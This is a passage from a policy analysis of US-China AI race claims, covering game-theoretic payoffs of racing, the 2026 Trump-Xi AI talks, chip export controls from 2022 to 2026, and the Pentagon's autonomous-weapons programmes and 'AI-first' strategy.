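Those who fear a Chinese AGI most can make their case without showing that China is racing to build one today. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, China's current plans matter less than how quickly it could change them. A country only a few months behind could start racing late and still win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that a group of allied democracies build such AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer to share the economic benefits with countries that became more democratic.

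Supporters of this view can also argue that the lack of visible evidence proves little. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ weapons programme until a defector exposed it in 1989. Software is easier to hide than a weapons plant, although the data centres needed to train large models are not. China might also steal the technology instead of developing it. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AGI to the atomic bomb, whose design Soviet spies had stolen, and warned that American AI laboratories were poorly protected (Fortune, 2024).

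The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an agreement to limit either.

Even a small chance of a Chinese AGI programme might seem enough to justify racing, as the payoff table from the earlier model shows. In that table, restraining while the rival raced was worth 0, and a state did better to race if it thought the chance of its rival racing was above 1/3. If that payoff is changed from 0 to −97 to represent coming second to AGI, racing is the better choice when the chance that China is racing exceeds 1%.

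This result changes if racing is itself dangerous. Suppose the United States might lose control of an AI it built in a hurry, that this would be as bad as coming second, and that the other payoffs stay the same.

| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | Racing is better if the chance that China is racing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 21% |

To justify an American race, the chance that China is racing must always be about one percentage point higher than the danger of racing. These figures favour racing, because they are based on the assumptions that an American decision to race does not make China more likely to race, and that if only China races, the result is always as bad as possible for the United States. Even so, a 10% chance that China is racing would not justify racing for someone who puts the danger at 20%. Much of the argument is therefore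 about whether people could control AGI, which cannot be learned from intelligence about Beijing.

Some people who urged America to win have acknowledged the danger of racing. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Later that year Wang, Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seemed worse.

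### Would the winner stay ahead?

Kahl doubts that the AI race will have a single winner. He expects the United States to keep its lead in the most advanced models and China to do better at selling cheaper AI abroad and building it into factories and machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including races to use AI in the economy and in national security. Kahl expects a long competition and wants the two countries to manage the risks of advanced AI together while they compete. He does not claim that China is harmless or uninterested in leading.

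Asia Society similarly points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The comparison does not fully answer Aschenbrenner, because he expected AI to improve so fast that a lead of months would be decisive. The disagreement is over whether AI will speed up its own development that much. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described this possibility in December 2026 as central to the American debate on technology controls (*Recursive Self-Denial*).

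Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether China is racing at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. His claim is about the strongest versions of the story. Chinese officials also see a contest, and have written of AI as a field of international competition since 2017.

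In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a reply published in October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue against racing because America might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. They find that China does not "yet" appear to be racing to superintelligence, and note that neither China nor America has imposed the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

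Rendall and colleagues' most useful criticism is of Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. They answer that this assumes China would wait instead of attacking first, and would then accept American terms or be too weak to resist them. It also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that Trump's government would. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

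They are less sure about war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and because attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous. They think war might still happen if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Andreessen's warning about spies is also an argument against racing. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If China can steal American models, building them faster will give China better models too, unless the laboratories become secure first.

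### Is the claim changing China?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, where he also works, raises the same concern. In Merton's strict sense, the prophecy would fulfil itself only if the story led China to join a race for AGI that it would otherwise have stayed out of. Nobody has shown that this has happened, although there are some signs of a reaction.

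In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leaders of AI companies not to travel to the United States, citing security. The state-owned Bank of China also announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in financing for the AI industry. The travel advice suggests that officials want to protect AI knowledge from the Americans. The bank's money may have little to do with AGI, because China had wanted a large AI industry since at least 2017. The 2026 five-year plan refers to general AI, possibly in response to American talk about AGI, but it includes no reason for the reference and commits the government to very little.

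The evidence of an effect on Chinese debates about safety is more direct. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one person's account, but it shows how the claim could influence China without changing its budgets. Officials who want to build faster can quote the American plan, and then those who want to slow down have to explain why China should hold back alone.

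Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times reported, some Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted to talk about AI because China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American restrictions and thought these would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They were reacting more to export controls than to speeches about AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* likewise describes the controls and China's responses as snowballing.

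*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) found that by late 2026 China's AI industry could no longer easily treat safety as a minor issue. This is some evidence against the idea that American talk of a race had silenced the people in China who worry about safety, though it does not mean that Chinese companies have slowed down.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. Officials first met for these talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, in the first US-China dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office. Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time, as Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

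After the Washington summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. China's Foreign Ministry issued only a one-page statement. The statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

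Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed on basic safeguards, but also that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

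The talks show that belief in a race need not prevent cooperation. Bessent led the American side in preparing the incident channel only months after writing on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than America set the global standard. Trump also still describes AI as a race with China. In September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would continue to.

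In the stag hunt described earlier, each side holds back only if it expects the other to. The agreements announced so far give neither side much reason to expect that, because they don't limit how powerful an AI either country may build or provide a way to check what the other is building. A channel for communicating during incidents could still stop an accident from turning into a war, even if both countries kept racing. After Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the Soviet Union kept building ICBMs for years.

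## Chip export controls and China's response, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run the most powerful AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. These export controls are the best present-day test of whether acting on a claim about a rival changes the rival's behavior, because American officials explained their reasons before they acted and each rule has a date. The US also later relaxed some of the rules, which showed what China would do when it could buy again.

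### Why Washington chose chips

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had made the case three weeks earlier in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He said a competitor, plainly China, was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and would spend "nearly limitless resources" to do it. His host was a group that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended tighter limits on chip-making machines the year before.

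Officials believed that leadership in AI would decide who had military and economic power, and that computing power was the easiest part of AI to withhold. Anyone could read a published method or copy a dataset, but only a few companies could design or make the best AI chips, and all relied on American software or machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave a narrower purpose. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) refers to high-end chips "used in military applications". But the rules also covered civilian buyers because, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials had concluded that they could keep chips from the Chinese armed forces only by keeping them from everyone in China. They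 had concluded this after the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015, and one of the centres, at the National University of Defense Technology, kept getting them through shell companies.

### What the 2022 rules restricted

The new rules covered any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Chips for video games, which work alone, stayed legal.

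American officials expected China to respond by making its own chips, so they restricted chipmaking too. Factories anywhere in the world that used American technology could not make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Chinese factories could no longer buy American machines for making processors at 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer technology), and Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts to build such machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. According to CSIS, the United States was now trying to push Chinese chipmaking back below the level it had already reached.

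Critics had already argued that the policy would backfire. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, and they expected a ban on it to give Chinese designers the customers they needed to catch up. CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought the limits on factories and machines would prevent Chinese companies from taking advantage of the ban. People still disagree about which effect is stronger.

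### Nvidia's workaround and DeepSeek

Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that matched the restricted chips' processing speed for AI training but exchanged data more slowly. Both were legal for about a year, until BIS dropped the condition about data exchange in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of that kind of memory.

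On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1, which worked through intermediate steps before answering. R1 did about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had first released four months earlier. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download R1 and run it. A week later DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

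Much of the shock came from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported as the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1. The run used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each. The $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but many commentators treated it as the whole cost of matching OpenAI.

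Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The Sputnik comparison fits in a way Andreessen may not have intended, because both were real achievements that also helped mislead people. Sputnik made Americans more willing to believe false forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and R1 made a misleading cost figure famous. Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept its rocket designs secret, DeepSeek made its work freely available.

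People with opposing aims cited R1 to support their positions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it made export controls more important. He thought its cost fitted a general fall in the price of training, and that the far stronger AI he expected in 2026 or 2027 would need millions of chips, which controls could still keep from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supported this argument in 2024 when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. David Sacks cited R1 as a reason to remove rules on American companies. OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked for more freedom to train on copyrighted work, and opponents of the controls cited R1 as evidence that they had failed. Amodei and Sacks each already favoured these policies before R1 came out, so it probably changed how urgently people argued more than what they wanted.

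R1 was poor evidence about the controls then in force, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that were legal under the 2022 rules but banned in 2023. DeepSeek's success mainly exposed a gap that BIS had since closed. It does support the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, since DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to get around the H800's slow connections. But they published their methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

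### From withholding chips to selling them

At the end of its term, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also reversed its own policy on Nvidia's H20 chip, halting sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

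In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. From January 2026, US officials reviewed each application individually, and the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

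The new policy was based on a different theory of how to stay ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months lobbying for the H200 decision. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

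In most of the earlier cases, people who wanted weapons or research money gained from a frightening picture of the rival, but here the beneficiary was a company that wanted to trade with the rival. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that once the government was willing to let American chipmakers sell China chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, they had a reason to exaggerate how good the Chinese chips were. Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", which McGuire called "patently false". McGuire has an interest too, since he helped run the policy that Huang wanted to loosen.

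By November 2026 the policy had partly reversed again. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week later Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s there, without explaining why. New American rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly equal to 760 H200s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the details, including new licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

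Trade talks seem to have affected the timing of such decisions at least as much as any estimate of Chinese AI. BIS (2026), unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. The Treasury secretary had just accused Lutnick's department of acting late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

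### What China was already doing

China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and much of what looks like a response to the controls continued older plans.

| | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Buying Chinese | A 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components by 2025 | From 2025, officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones |
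| Huawei's AI chips | Ascend 910 launched in 2019, made in Taiwan | Ascend production moved to China |

The fund's third phase was worth about 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), a third of which came from six large state banks. It was the largest phase yet, but the phases had come five years apart, and the second was already 47% larger than the first. Another 47% rise would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might explain the remaining 44 billion, or about $6 billion. Two earlier phases are a weak basis for a trend, and the fund is only part of what China spends on chips. The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan, promised in January 2025, was for the whole AI industry.

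Huawei's effort was partly a response to earlier American action. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology and from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made its chips. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, but made none until 2024. According to CSIS, Huawei announced in 2022, before the October rules, that it would pursue an all-Chinese supply chain. Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines because they expected tighter controls. China was therefore reacting before October 2022, both to what the United States had done to Huawei and to what it might do next.

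Some of China's later steps were clearly reactions to what American officials did or said. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted memory chips, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used to make some chips. In July 2025, about two weeks after Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the H20. They then pressed Chinese companies not to buy it. The Chinese government already had reasons to want companies to buy Chinese chips, but Lutnick had described on television the dependence it was trying to escape.

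### When China could buy again

If China had been turning to its own chips only because the United States refused to sell it better ones, the decision to offer the H200 should have brought it back to Nvidia. Chinese companies did want the H200. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, put the price of an eight-H200 server at more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

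The Chinese government held back imports of H200s until August 2026, when it let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips where possible.

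Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. That figure is hard to reconcile with others. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in mid-July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. Nearly all of the 600,000 would therefore have had to arrive in under four months. Nvidia reported selling China only $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, which would be $4,000 for each chip in the stockpile. Either the stockpile was smaller or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold. In all of these reports, however, the main obstacle by then was in Beijing.

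Supporters and critics of the controls can both explain this. Critics can say that the controls convinced China never to rely on American chips again, and that the reversals over the H20 reinforced that view. Supporters can answer that China had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014 and would have limited Nvidia's sales as soon as Huawei had an alternative to sell. Chinese leaders' private discussions might show which explanation is right, but they remain secret.

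### Did the controls buy time or build a competitor?

The argument that the controls slowed China rests mainly on the number and quality of its chips. McGuire cited a Bloomberg forecast that Huawei would make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, up from 300,000 in 2025. The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was lower, at 200,000. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million chips in 2025, and McGuire thought each was five or six times as good as one of Huawei's. These figures imply that Nvidia's output, adjusted for quality, was roughly 80 to 150 times Huawei's, although Nvidia sells to the whole world. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, assuming for simplicity that both companies made only their best chip.

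Huawei has since moved up the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. McGuire based his comparison on the slower schedule, so he may have overstated the gap in quality. But Huawei admits that it cannot make enough chips, and an earlier release does not fix that. It recently raised the price of one current chip by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of those chips, but leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's.

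Market-share figures support the other reading, that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and a smaller Chinese designer, Cambricon, to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will take 90% of a market in which Nvidia held 95% in 2022.

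In 2022, the critics predicted that Chinese chipmakers would gain those customers, and the revenue can pay for better designs. But both governments have restricted the market, so a large share of it is little evidence of how good the chips are. The 90% forecast may also be too high. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

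The Asia Society estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models is only two or three months, which is the most awkward figure for supporters of the controls. If the controls were meant to secure as large a lead in AI as possible, they have not done so in four years. But the narrow gap does not show that they helped China catch up. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists ways that Chinese developers have got around the controls, including smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The November rule addresses rented computing power. A wider gap in 2027 would be evidence that such workarounds had kept it narrow.

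The controls appear to have left China short of computing power, but its models are not far behind, and Huawei has found customers more easily. American companies still control about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. This lead matters more for serving millions of users or running many experiments at once than for building one good model. It is therefore plausible that the controls delayed China, but the value of the delay depends on whether the United States gains more from it than Chinese chipmakers do.

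### The four questions

Sullivan's claim about China was partly accurate. The Chinese government wanted to overtake the United States, as its 2017 AI plan made clear, but "nearly limitless resources" was an exaggeration. By 2022 the national chip fund had raised about 343 billion yuan (roughly $50 billion) in eight years, while the American CHIPS Act, passed a month before Sullivan spoke, provided $52 billion. Local subsidies and cheap loans made China's total larger, though still limited. The further belief that a lead in AI would be decisive remains unproved.

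The claim changed policy. Sullivan publicly replaced the older goal of a limited lead with the goal of as large a lead as possible, and the rules that followed three weeks later closely matched it. Trump's reversals show that the same rivalry could also be used to justify selling the chips.

China's clearest responses to the controls were to restrict its own exports and steer companies away from Nvidia. There is weaker evidence that the controls made it spend much more on chips. Even without them, China would have had a chip fund, a target for self-sufficiency and Huawei, which earlier American restrictions had already forced to find Chinese suppliers. But its AI companies would probably have kept buying from Nvidia for longer, since they were still trying to buy its chips in 2026. The controls probably sped up a move toward self-sufficiency that China's government already wanted.

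China already had this ambition before the United States acted on it, so this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. In one respect the effect has even been the opposite, because American fear of a Chinese race to the most powerful AI led to controls that made such a race harder for China. Rhodium Group found that the shortage of computing power encouraged China to concentrate on cheap models and on using them widely, although laboratories such as Zhipu still want to build AGI. The controls will have this effect only as long as Huawei and SMIC cannot make enough good chips, and they have given both companies more customers and more reason to make them.

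## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons and "AI-first" strategy, 2023–2026

On 28 August 2023, less than a year after the first chip controls, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme, promising that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her telling a defence industry audience that Replicator would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people."

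This claim about China was broadly accurate. China's navy has more ships than the American navy, and analysts can count ships in satellite images. But Hicks was describing ordinary forces and did not say that China had thousands of autonomous weapons. As in the Third Offset Strategy nine years earlier, the Pentagon chose autonomy to counter other kinds of weapons.

### A promise before a weapon

*Move Fast and Scale* (2026) is an insiders' account of the programme by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. They recall that in June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested delivering one kind of equipment quickly, because a visible success would make it easier to reform how the Pentagon buys everything else. Shanaberger presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse", and Hicks later settled on drones. Hicks had long thought the armed services were neglecting them, and the command responsible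 for the Pacific had recently explained how it could use them.

Hicks's team started with China as the rival and then looked for a suitable technology, whereas Robert Kahn at DARPA had kept his technical plan and changed the rival. Fear of China therefore seems to have influenced what the Pentagon bought. But Hicks had been trying to speed up purchasing since 2021 and would probably have wanted a similar programme anyway. Others supported Replicator for reasons largely unrelated to China. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, told Congress it was necessary to reverse a "death spiral" in which major weapons cost more and the armed forces get fewer of them.

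Hicks announced the number and the deadline before anyone had chosen the systems. Her team had told few people in the Pentagon, so that nobody could weaken or delay the plan, and expected the speech to make it irreversible. She and Sherman compare this to *The Hunt for Red October*, in which a Soviet submarine captain commits himself and his officers to defecting by announcing it in a letter to his superiors. In van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, promises gradually become obligations, but Hicks tried to create the obligation in a single speech.

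Other officials soon repeated her reason. In the House Armed Services Committee transcript of an October 2023 hearing, Mike Gallagher, a subcommittee chairman, called "sheer mass" the Chinese Communist Party's greatest asymmetric advantage. In November the Defense Innovation Unit (2023), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, listed countering China's mass as Replicator's first aim. But Gallagher also warned against taking money from long-range anti-ship missiles to pay for Replicator, so people who agreed about China's numbers could still disagree about whether drones were the best response.

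### Hundreds instead of thousands

Replicator's budget was about $1 billion over two years. Hicks publicly put the cost at about 0.5% of the defence budget, but $500 million a year was less than 0.1% of a budget well above $700 billion.

The first systems reached the armed forces in May 2024, including the Switchblade 600, a small flying weapon that circles until its operator finds a target. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025, when it had promised thousands. Hicks and Sherman cite a former official who gave the same figure but added that thousands more were on contract. Both left the Pentagon in January 2025, and they write that they do not know whether it met the goal by August.

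Congress was partly responsible for the delay. It passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) also attributes the delay to the lack of a permanent office to run the programme.

Secrecy made Replicator hard for outsiders to judge. Hicks wanted Beijing to know the goal and the deadline because she hoped they would deter an attack. But she kept most details from Chinese spies, and some members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information. The Congressional Research Service listed basic questions that remained open in January 2026, including whether the chosen drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific.

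Three days after Hicks's speech, Chinese state television broadcast an item about the American plan "against China", with a hologram of Hicks standing beside the newsreader. A year later it devoted half an hour to the Replicator "conspiracy". State television had turned an American promise into a claim about a rival, though some Chinese commentators called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Television is poor evidence of what Chinese generals think, and these programmes do not show that China bought more drones because of Replicator. China had been testing drone swarms since at least 2017.

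### From a programme to a command

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It then requested far more money for this work.

| Financial year | Money for Replicator or DAWG |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million, which the Pentagon asked to move from other programmes |
| 2024 | $200 million from Congress |
| 2025 | $500 million requested |
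| 2026 | $225.9 million for DAWG |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion requested for DAWG |

Trimble, in *Debrief*, describes the 2027 request for DAWG as perhaps the most generous in the defence proposal. It was about 240 times DAWG's budget for the year before, but that comparison exaggerates the growth. DAWG's director, Marks (2026), told senators in March 2026 that the group was also using money from a separate spending law. Hicks and Sherman estimate that this law, passed in July 2025, put $4–8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. The 2027 request was still roughly 7 to 14 times that amount.

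According to the news aggregator Puresource News, only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53 billion relied on reconciliation, an unusual procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. By June 2026, Senate appropriators doubted that another reconciliation bill for defence would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the bill failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

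The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft budget, *Defense, 2027*, added only $3 billion for DAWG. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee called China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "increasingly aligned adversaries", but it wanted steady annual increases and wrote that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not be enough. It made a similar objection to the funding of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

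The draft set aside $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and $14 billion for the F-35. By Scharre's budget test, the fighter was still the higher priority, at least in the Senate, although other parts of the bill also funded some drones.

While Congress argued over money, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon. In July 2026 he put unmanned systems under a manager who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from all the armed services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

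Hegseth justified the new command mainly by pointing to what drones had already done in war. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". He named the team preparing the command Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415.

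The team's leaders issued a schedule on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- By 4 December 2026, tell the armed services to create careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, discuss with Congress the command's powers to buy equipment.
- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump a choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, have the command ready to begin operating.

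They added that if Congress did not pass the necessary law, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". Three years after Hicks's speech, the promise had become a plan for a headquarters under a four-star officer. Once people have built careers in such a command, it will be harder to close than Replicator was, even if the original reason for creating it turns out to be wrong.

At the same event, Hegseth set up Project Meridian to imagine future wars and identify the technology they will require. One of its directors is Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which makes at least two of the drones the Pentagon chose for Replicator. Luckey will therefore help decide which technology the armed forces should seek while his company sells such technology to them.

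### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth had already ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster. He issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about them three days later (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In the main one, a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told the military to become an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.

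Hegseth treated it as certain throughout that rivals were racing. He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He used the phrase "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about making software parts easy to replace, and did not argue that such a race existed. He named no rival country and described no rival's weapon, although a classified annex may do so. He referred only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and said that the United States was already ahead of them. The only cause he gave for the race was the speed of innovation at American companies.

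He then gave deadlines, most of which ran from the date of the memorandum.

| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 days | List the data each part of the department holds, appoint officers to lead the use of AI, and choose at least three more AI projects in each service, command and agency |
| 60 days | Submit plans for hiring AI specialists |
| 90 days | Set benchmarks for whether AI models answer "objectively" |
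| 180 days | Put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services |
| Six months | Give the first demonstrations of seven leading projects |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Make the newest AI models available to the armed forces |

Three of the seven projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge will test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network will develop AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to attacking a target. Ender's Foundry will build simulations to keep the United States ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. Of the last two, one will give three million staff access to commercial AI models and the other will develop agents for office work.

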